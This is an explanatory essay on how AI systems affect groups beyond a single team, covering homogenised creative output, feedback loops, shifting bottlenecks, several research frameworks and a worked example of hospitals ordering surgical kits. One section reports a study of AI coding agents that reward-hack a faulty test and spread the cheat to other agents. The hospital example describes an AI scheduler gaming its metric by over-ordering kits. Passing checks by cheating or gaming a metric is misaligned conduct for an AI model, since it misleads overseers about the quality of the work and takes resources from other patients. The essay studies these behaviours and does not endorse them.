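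Researchers have found similar effects in other kinds of work. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes a study by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski in which ideas from people using ChatGPT were more similar to one another than ideas from people working without it. Advertisements made with an AI partner also resembled one another more in Ju and Aral's experiment. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) cites a crowdsourcing contest, studied by Boussioux and colleagues, in which solutions from people working alone were more novel, while solutions from people using AI were more feasible and valuable. A company that needs only one workable solution may welcome that trade-off.

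*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that AI help improved individual work and reduced effort, but that variety across the whole group fell as more people adopted the same agent. The paper also uses fitted models to predict variety in untested settings. These predictions could help a company decide how widely to introduce an agent, but they are weaker evidence than the experiments.

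What the AI does also matters. In a preregistered experiment, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), native and non-native English speakers wrote creative metaphors. Variety fell when the AI supplied the ideas, but not when it refined people's own ideas. Getting ideas from the AI generally improved a writer's ratings, so writers who care about their ratings have a reason to choose the method that reduces variety. When non-native speakers worked on ideas with the AI in their own language, however, both their ratings and the group's variety benefited.

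Varying the AI may also help. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) found no loss of variety when people got ideas from deliberately different AI personas. The study was small and was presented as a proof of concept.

Less variety is sometimes an advantage. If 100 programmers let the same agent format their code, they can read each other's work more easily. Whether sameness is harmful depends on what people want from the whole collection, so they can't judge it by rating each piece separately.

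### Feedback between people and AI

Many AI systems learn from people's choices and then influence what people choose next. Those later choices become new training data, in a loop that Dino Pedreschi, Luca Pappalardo and colleagues describe in *Human-AI Coevolution* (2025).

Suppose many drone crews can choose between two equally good routes, a ridge and a valley. At first, 52% take the ridge. The navigators learn from past flights and start recommending the more popular route. If 30% of crews follow the recommendation and the rest choose as before, 66% will take the ridge. The share stays there if the independent crews never change their habits. But if they split between the routes in the same proportions as all crews did in the previous round, the ridge's share rises to 76%, then 84%, and eventually approaches 100%. A slight initial preference becomes almost universal, though nobody has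 learned anything new about the routes.

A researcher studying one crew would see a sensible recommendation and a good flight. The researcher would have to compare many crews over time to see that the valley was emptying or that the ridge had become crowded.

Hiring algorithms could produce a similar loop. The pymetrics algorithms learned from the game results of an employer's current staff. If an employer mostly hires people the algorithm recommends and later retrains it on the new staff, the algorithm will learn from its own earlier choices. The new training data won't include suitable applicants it rejected, because they never got to do the job.

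These examples show how feedback could work, but not how strong it is in practice. That is hard to measure because researchers can rarely observe the same population without the AI system. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a research agenda by social and computer scientists, adds that the feedback loops often run through several systems. Someone may get information from one AI system and share it through another, on a platform where other systems collect data. Each system's designers tend to consider only their own part.

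Feedback can also increase variety. The program AlphaGo first learned the board game Go from records of human games, then improved by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol, playing one famous move that went against centuries of conventional wisdom. According to *AI Behavioral Science*, people who studied AI play then developed many new strategies. AlphaGo could add to human play because it had learned from its own games as well as human ones.

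### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents can also pick up habits directly from one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied *reward hacking*, which means exploiting a flaw in grading to earn a passing score. In 17 preregistered experiments, 20,111 agents built on six frontier models worked on programming problems that included a faulty test. Agents could pass this test only by writing code that the instructions forbade. An honest agent could instead submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

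When agents built on the model gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw those cheats in the record still cheated.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted correct code. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test,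 the share of agents that cheated reached only 12%.

The comparison between 44% and 2% is less reliable than the others because, after the first round, whether an agent had cheating neighbours no longer depended only on chance. But Vaid controlled what each agent saw in the team experiments, and those results give good reason to think that exposure to cheating caused much of the difference.

A rare fault can therefore reach many agents. If 2% of agents cheat without any prompting and each agent sees the work of six others, about 11% will see work from at least one agent that cheated. A company that tested the agent alone would record only the 2% and might reasonably consider the agent safe. A programmer's agent could then start cheating after months of honest work because it had read code written by another team's agent.

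The cheating stopped when agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 followed the rules. In a different experiment, however, agents continued in the same conversation, and 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Every agent in the networks used gpt-5.6-luna, so a network with a mixture of models might behave quite differently. None of the experiments included people who could have stepped in.

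### Work that moves elsewhere

When AI speeds up one team's work, another team may have to handle the extra output. Suppose five laboratories each produce two hypotheses a week and share a facility that can test 12. With AI, each laboratory produces four. A study of any one laboratory would find that its output had doubled, but the facility can still test only 12 of the 20 new hypotheses. The number tested rises by 20%, from 10 to 12, and the queue grows by eight a week.

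Something like this may be happening in science. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research become easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

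These are scientists' own estimates, and a survey can't show that AI caused the backlogs. A longer list of hypotheses can also be useful if it lets a laboratory test better ones. But someone then has to choose well, and this may become another bottleneck. In the Procter & Gamble experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, people with AI were less likely to pick the best of their own ideas.

Ju and Aral found that an AI partner replaced much of a human partner's output, but their experiment couldn't show what would happen to workers whom employers no longer needed. Some might find better work, and others might take jobs that someone else would have had. *AI Behavioral Science* points out that the effect on wages and employment depends on where workers lose jobs, where employers need more workers, and what follows from those changes.

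Economists have measured such effects outside AI. In a French experiment, Bruno Crépon and colleagues (2013) varied the share of young jobseekers in each area who were offered help finding work. Those offered help were more likely to find a stable job at first, but partly at the expense of jobseekers in the same area who weren't. Researchers could test AI assistance similarly by giving it to a different share of firms in each town and also following the firms and workers that didn't get it.

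## What broader frameworks have been proposed, and what do they add?

Researchers can't describe the results across every firm in a town with one team's goal and score, so they have proposed frameworks for studying something larger than a team. Cooperative AI starts from the parties' conflicting interests. Others start from the links between teams or from the behaviour of whole populations.

### Levels above the team

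The mildest change keeps the team and adds levels above it. In 2005 Erik Hollnagel and David Woods described people and their machines as a *joint cognitive system*, a single unit whose performance matters more than what either part knows. For the drone crew, this would mean asking whether the pilot and the navigation software together keep the aircraft on course. In *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, Xu (2025) applies the idea to AI by treating the AI system as a second cognitive agent, describing both agents with Endsley's account of situation awareness, and leaving the final decision to the person. This part of Xu's framework is close to the team model.

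Xu then links many such systems into a *joint cognitive ecosystem*. In road traffic, this includes drivers and their cars, the traffic-control system and the command centre. Suppose a car's software sends its driver down a side street to avoid a jam, just as the city closes that street for an ambulance. The driver and the car have worked together well, but the car lacks a link to the city's system. Studying only the driver and the car would not reveal this fault.

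Xu doesn't test this idea, and says researchers still need to develop theories and methods for such ecosystems. Xu also shares much of the team model's optimism, expecting systems to collaborate through shared awareness and trust and mentioning conflict only between systems from different cultures. But if the car's maker cares about its customers' journey times and the city cares about quiet side streets, sharing more information won't resolve the conflict.

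*AI Behavioral Science* proposes studying AI at the level of individuals, organisations, and ecosystems of markets and societies, without assuming that everyone wants the same thing. At each level, researchers would examine what role the AI has, who has the right to decide, and how people respond. What happens in one part of a system can change another. For example, scientists who expect an AI system to review their papers may choose different projects.

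The agenda also contains a prediction about firm size, which team research could hardly make because it usually takes a team's membership as given. In a model of firms that contain both people and AI agents, more competent AI makes firms smaller in the short to medium run. In the long run, larger firms dominated by AI may emerge if AI agents become good enough at coordinating. *AI Behavioral Science* proposes comparing this prediction with data on firm size, staffing and AI adoption, but reports no such test. A test would also need to measure how well the agents coordinate, because otherwise both shrinking and growing firms would seem to confirm the prediction.

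### Order without a common goal

In *Multi-Agent Systems*, Gal and Grosz (2022) study *mixed-agent groups*, in which people and computer agents may collaborate, compete or get in each other's way. They reserve the word "collaboration" for groups with an overarching goal. A self-driving car doesn't share a destination with the drivers and pedestrians around it, so they are not a team, but the car still has to avoid hitting them.

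Social norms can partly take the place of a team's common goal, as they do for the motorway drivers that Klein, Feltovich and colleagues described. Gal and Grosz also point out that a software agent often needs to consider a person's plans only where they affect its own actions. For instance, a driving assistant that detects a traffic jam should interrupt the driver only if the driver might go that way.

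Ofra Amir and colleagues tested a related idea in the laboratory. Their program calculated how much each person's work affected everyone else's and sent people the information most relevant to them. People who used the program were more productive and felt less overloaded than those who used standard methods. In 2022 Gal and Grosz judged that such laboratory successes had not yet led to large-scale use. Their assessment is now out of date for self-driving cars, which carry paying passengers through ordinary traffic.

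Norms work less well when someone gains by breaking them. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, therefore give rules a larger part. They list four properties that a population of AI agents needs before it counts as a society:

- *Individualised objectives*: each agent pursues its own or its user's interests, even against the others.
- *Rules and governance*: a platform or institution limits what agents may do and deals with violations.
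- *Autonomy*: the agents themselves make most of the decisions.
- *Scale and complexity*: many agents affect one another over a long time.

A group of agents that plan, write and review code for one project lacks the first property, because its members have different jobs but no interests of their own. The separate conversations of a chatbot that serves a billion people don't influence one another, so the chatbot lacks the last property.

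Changing the rules can change how agents behave without changing the agents, so Lee and colleagues conclude that safety depends on institutions as well as models. In a simulated market they cite, only strict enforcement curbed collusion between agents. But such simulations often have only two agents. One simulation with 10,000 agents gave them cooperative goals and fixed rules, and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, outsiders can't tell how much users are steering the agents. Lee and colleagues find no agent society yet that is complete by their own standard, so researchers have tested the idea only in parts.

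### Machines that change how people treat each other

An AI system can also affect interactions between people that it takes no part in. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024), in *Human-machine social systems*, treat people and machines as a single social system and distinguish three kinds of effect. Suppose a company adds bots (automated accounts) to its discussion forum. A *first-order* effect arises because bots behave differently from people, for instance by posting all night, and would occur even if nobody knew the bots were there. A *second-order* effect arises because people answer bots differently, perhaps more curtly, and because bots answer each other. A *third-order* effect arises when all this changes how people treat one another. They might become curt with colleagues too, or start to suspect that a colleague's post came from a bot.

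Most experiments on human-AI teams test for second-order effects. The bystander effect seen with Google's Team Agent was third-order, because colleagues stopped answering each other's requests once the agent had replied.

In a 2017 experiment by Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis, each person in a network had to choose a different colour from their neighbours. Bots in central positions helped the groups finish sooner if they occasionally acted at random. They also reduced conflicts between people, even when people knew they were dealing with bots. The random moves helped groups that had got stuck, although the standards for a good teammate would count such unpredictability as a fault. In another game, bots trained to behave like people made mixed groups do worse than groups of only people or only bots.

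Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe an experiment in which Shirado and colleagues had pairs of people remotely drive robotic vehicles in a repeated coordination task, with or without automatic braking or steering. The researchers recorded who gave way in each round and what happened after they switched the assistance off. The assistance affected reciprocity between the drivers in ways that a measure of immediate performance would have missed.

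Tsvetkova and colleagues also advise regulators to protect variety among machines, which is advice that studying a single team couldn't provide. Trading algorithms tend to react similarly to the same public information. They didn't cause the sudden crash in American share prices in 2010, but they made it worse. By contrast, when Wikipedia's main anti-vandalism bot stopped working, other bots, people with specialised tools and people using ordinary browsers eventually dealt with the vandalism, though more slowly than usual.

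Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, make a similar case for varied groups of AI agents in research. For decades, most doctors thought excess acid caused stomach ulcers, and an influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria. A few dissenters kept pursuing the bacterial explanation, which proved correct. Singer and Garzino Demo argue that varied groups of agents would also pursue unpopular hypotheses for longer. Their argument rests mainly on mathematical models and human history. It also requires agents that think differently from one another, and because different companies' models make overlapping errors, using models from several companies may not be enough.

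Researchers have tested several of these mechanisms, some in careful experiments. But the idea that people and machines form one social system is a perspective, and it makes no single prediction that could be proved wrong. Tsvetkova and colleagues also warn that what helps in one setting can do harm in another. For example, random moves may help people agree on colours but could be dangerous in a self-driving car.

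### Teams with a history

Researchers who study *collective intelligence* try to measure a group's general ability across many kinds of task, rather than its score on one. A theoretical framework published in autumn 2026 extends this approach to human-AI teams that last through many cycles of work.

The framework adds history as a mechanism. Suppose the drone crew's navigator stores a note that the photographer always wants a low approach. The note is right in March but outdated in April, when the photographer changes cameras. In June, the navigator may still plan low approaches, and a pilot who joined in May may assume there is a good reason for them. Researchers couldn't observe this in an experiment that lasts one afternoon.

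The framework also has a useful rule that a software feature alone doesn't establish anything about the team. For example, an AI navigator with a perfect memory doesn't give the crew a good collective memory unless the pilot and photographer know what it has stored and use that information. Nobody has yet tested the framework as a whole. That would take months-long studies, but Hughes and Habli class many of the teams in aviation, rescue and games as ad hoc, meaning they formed only for the occasion.

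### The frameworks compared

| Framework | Unit studied | Goals | What researchers measure | What a designer or regulator could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team model | One team | Shared | Task score, trust, coordination | Design roles, messages and overrides |
| Joint cognitive ecosystem | Linked human-AI systems | Mostly shared | Safety and performance of the whole network | Connect systems that need each other's information |
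| Mixed-agent group | People and agents who affect one another | Shared or separate | Productivity, workload, agreements reached | Build in norms and avoid needless interruptions |
| Human-machine social system | A population of people and machines | Any mixture | Collective results, such as price swings | Keep machines varied and slow down very fast ones |
| AI behavioural science | Individuals, organisations and ecosystems | Often in conflict | Behaviour at each level, jobs, wages, inequality | Assign decision rights and prepare for job losses |
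| Lasting human-AI team | One team over many cycles of work | Shared | Ability across varied tasks | Plan for new members and outdated memories |
| AI agent society | Many autonomous agents under common rules | Separate | Collusion, norms, concentration of resources | Change the rules, for example with caps or penalties |

The frameworks that study units larger than a team mostly drop the assumption of a common goal, which makes them more realistic about markets and public services. But their remedies are harder to carry out. An engineer can give a pilot an override button, whereas keeping a market's algorithms varied requires someone with authority over many firms.

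### A hospital and its suppliers

Suppose five hospitals each plan 22 knee operations next week. Each operation needs a kit from the same supplier, which has only 100. At each hospital, a coordinator and an AI system schedule the operations and order the kits. The supplier's AI system divides the stock in proportion to the orders, so if every hospital orders 22, each gets 20 and postpones two operations.

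A team analysis of the first hospital would cover the coordinator, the surgeons and the AI scheduler. It might show that the coordinator hears about missing kits only the evening before, and that the scheduler underestimates how long difficult operations take. The recommendations would then be to give earlier warnings, show how certain each estimate is, and let the coordinator lock the times of operations that must not move. These are good recommendations, and the hospital could carry them out by itself.

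Now suppose the hospital judges the scheduler by how many planned operations go ahead, and the scheduler learns to order 44 kits.

| Orders | First hospital's operations | Each other hospital's operations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All order 22 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| First orders 44, others 22 | 22 | 16.7 | 88.7 |
| All order 44 | 20 | 20 | 100 |

The first hospital now carries out all 22 operations, so its team looks excellent. But 11 of its 33 kits sit unused in a storeroom, and the other four hospitals together postpone about 21 operations instead of 8. If their schedulers do the same, each hospital is back to 20 operations, and the supplier receives orders for 220 kits when patients need 110.

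An ecosystem analysis would follow the kits and the patients through all five hospitals. Its main recommendation would be to change how the supplier divides the stock, for example by releasing kits only for named patients with booked operations. A cap of 20 kits per hospital would also restore the total to 100. Lee and colleagues suggest caps or priority queues for a similar problem, in which the agents of well-resourced users take most of the appointment slots. For knee operations, a priority queue could send kits first to the patients who would be harmed most by waiting.

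The ecosystem analysis would also count postponed operations across the region, because patients at the other hospitals don't appear in the first team's score. It would check whether all five hospitals use the same forecasting software, which could make them raise their orders at the same time.

None of this would help a coordinator who ignores the scheduler's warnings, so the hospital still needs the team analysis. The wider analysis is also harder to carry out and act on, because five hospitals and a supplier would have to share their records, and somebody, perhaps a health authority, would need the power to impose the new rule.

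### Can the team model stretch?

Defenders of the team model can reply that the first analysis defined the team too narrowly. Organisational psychologists already study *multiteam systems*, in which several teams have their own immediate goals but share at least one larger goal. The hospitals' teams fill their schedules and the supplier's team manages its stock, but all of them want patients treated. An analyst would probably recommend a shared display of the stock, regular contact between the teams, and one score for all five hospitals, under which the order for 44 kits would count as a failure.

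This works if the hospitals share the larger goal, as they might in a single public health service. If they are private competitors that earn money from each operation, the first hospital will prefer 22 operations to 20 regardless of the joint score. It then needs a rule or a price to restrain it, much as the two drone crews did on their radio channel.

Researchers are also still studying how AI affects multiteam systems. A Northwestern University project funded by the US Army Research Laboratory aims to test this in a simulated space-exploration task. The planned experiments cover trust and conflict between teams as well as performance.

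A better argument for the team model is that it helps people decide what to build and test. Johnson and colleagues' interdependence tables lead to requirements such as "the navigator always asks before the aircraft enters the valley", which an engineer can implement and check. "Co-evolution", one of the aims of Xu's joint cognitive ecosystems, is much harder for an engineer to act on. The experiments with the software pilot likewise found a specific fault, that it didn't volunteer information, and suggested a specific repair.

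Prada, Homan and van Kleef (2024) argue in *Towards Sustainable Human-Agent Teams* that research has yet to take the team seriously as a unit. Most studies examine how a person relates to an agent, even when the two belong to a larger group. Tielman and colleagues made the same criticism of research on trust. Prada and colleagues also point out that researchers measure properties such as cohesion without giving agents any model of them. An agent may therefore excel at its task but be unable to notice that the team is splitting into factions.

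Prada and colleagues propose a framework that covers individuals, relationships between members, the team and the organisation around it. It traces how inputs, such as the team's size and incentives, affect its processes and then its results, which feed back into the inputs. For instance, a dissatisfied member may leave, which changes the team's composition. The framework suggests testable hypotheses, such as that a more autonomous agent will weaken people's sense of autonomy, or that a more skilful one will make them feel less competent. Prada and colleagues propose simulations, experiments with more than two members and trials in real organisations, but they report no results of their own.

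Much of the evidence does concern pairs rather than larger teams, as Hughes and Habli's review showed, so some apparent limits of the team model may be limits of the studies instead. But better studies of teams would not solve the kit shortage, because the patients who lose their operations are in other hospitals, outside the team's own organisation, which is the highest level in Prada and colleagues' framework.

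### Is team science itself inadequate?

Lawless (2025), in *Interdependence Exposes the Limits of Classical Team Science*, argues that the usual science of teams fails even for a single team. Lawless starts from the National Academies committee's view that a team's performance is not the sum of its members' performances, and infers that observers, whether inside or outside the team, lack information about what happens between members. Lawless also argues that questionnaires are unreliable because people lack information about themselves too. Researchers record interactions as independent pieces of data, and Lawless says nobody can reconstruct the interdependence from them, comparing them to the still frames of a film, which give only an illusion of movement.

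Lawless proposes a mathematical model inspired by quantum physics, in which a team has a limited supply of energy. Members whose jobs fit together well, like a cook, a waiter and a clerk in a restaurant, use little of it to hold the team together and have more left for the work. Emotional distress has the opposite effect. The model therefore predicts that competitors can detect when a team is in trouble, because it will use more energy on its own structure or produce less.

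The evidence for this is thin. Lawless compares two American sites that store radioactive waste in tanks. At Savannah River, where a citizens' advisory board decides by majority vote, operators have closed 8 of 51 tanks. At Hanford, where the board seeks consensus, they have closed none of 177. The sites could differ in many ways besides how their boards make decisions, and the comparison doesn't involve an AI teammate.

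*The Symmetry of Interdependence in Human–AI Teams* (2025), a longer statement of the theory, also overstates how new the theory is. The paper calls the model "one of the few, if only, mathematical models of interdependence", but game theorists have modelled interdependent choices for decades.

Lawless has a point about some data, since an average of separate questionnaires can easily miss what happens between people. But researchers can keep the order of events. The coordination score for drone crews, for example, depends on how long one member takes to act after another sends a message. The film comparison also weakens Lawless's argument, because a film's frames are not independent, and the audience couldn't follow the story if someone shuffled them.

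### Who is responsible for an ecosystem?

Crooked Timber's *Your platform is not an ecosystem* (2022) objects to technology companies calling their own products ecosystems. It argues that the metaphor diverts attention and responsibility by counting the company's profit and control as part of the ecosystem and leaving out the harm to everyone else. It recommends "built environments" instead, because people designed these systems and wrote their rules.

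Jiang, in *(AI)sland Ecologies*, agrees that the ecosystem metaphor hides the materials, places and relationships on which AI depends. But Jiang thinks ecology can sometimes be connected with technology, and looks to the Indigenous traditions of Pacific islands for a better idea of ecology. Jiang's remedy would then be a different picture of an ecosystem, whereas Crooked Timber would stop using the word to describe company platforms.

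Crooked Timber's complaint fits a single company's platform best. In the hospital example, no company owns the whole system, and nobody intended the hospitals to compete for kits by inflating their orders. "Ecosystem" is a reasonable word for that, because it draws attention to effects that pass from one organisation to another. But it also suggests that nobody decided how to share the kits, just as nobody decides how fish in a pond share food. A report that "the ecosystem ran short of kits" would leave out the supplier's decision to divide the stock in proportion to orders and the first hospital's decision to judge its scheduler by completed operations.

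The frameworks differ on whether simple algorithms count as members of a society. Tsvetkova and colleagues count even simple trading algorithms as members of a social system. Lee and colleagues say that algorithms which rigidly follow a programmed strategy form a society of the firms that run them, not of the algorithms. The difference hardly matters for predicting a crash, but Lee and colleagues' description is more useful for working out who should be held responsible, because it identifies the firms.

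More autonomous agents make this harder, since a firm may not have foreseen what its agent would do. But people still choose the agent's goal, its permissions and the rules of the market it enters. A regulator using an ecosystem analysis could require a record of who made each of these choices and who has the power to change it. In the case of the knee operations, the supplier would be responsible for the rule that divides the kits, and the first hospital's managers for the target that led their scheduler to order 44.
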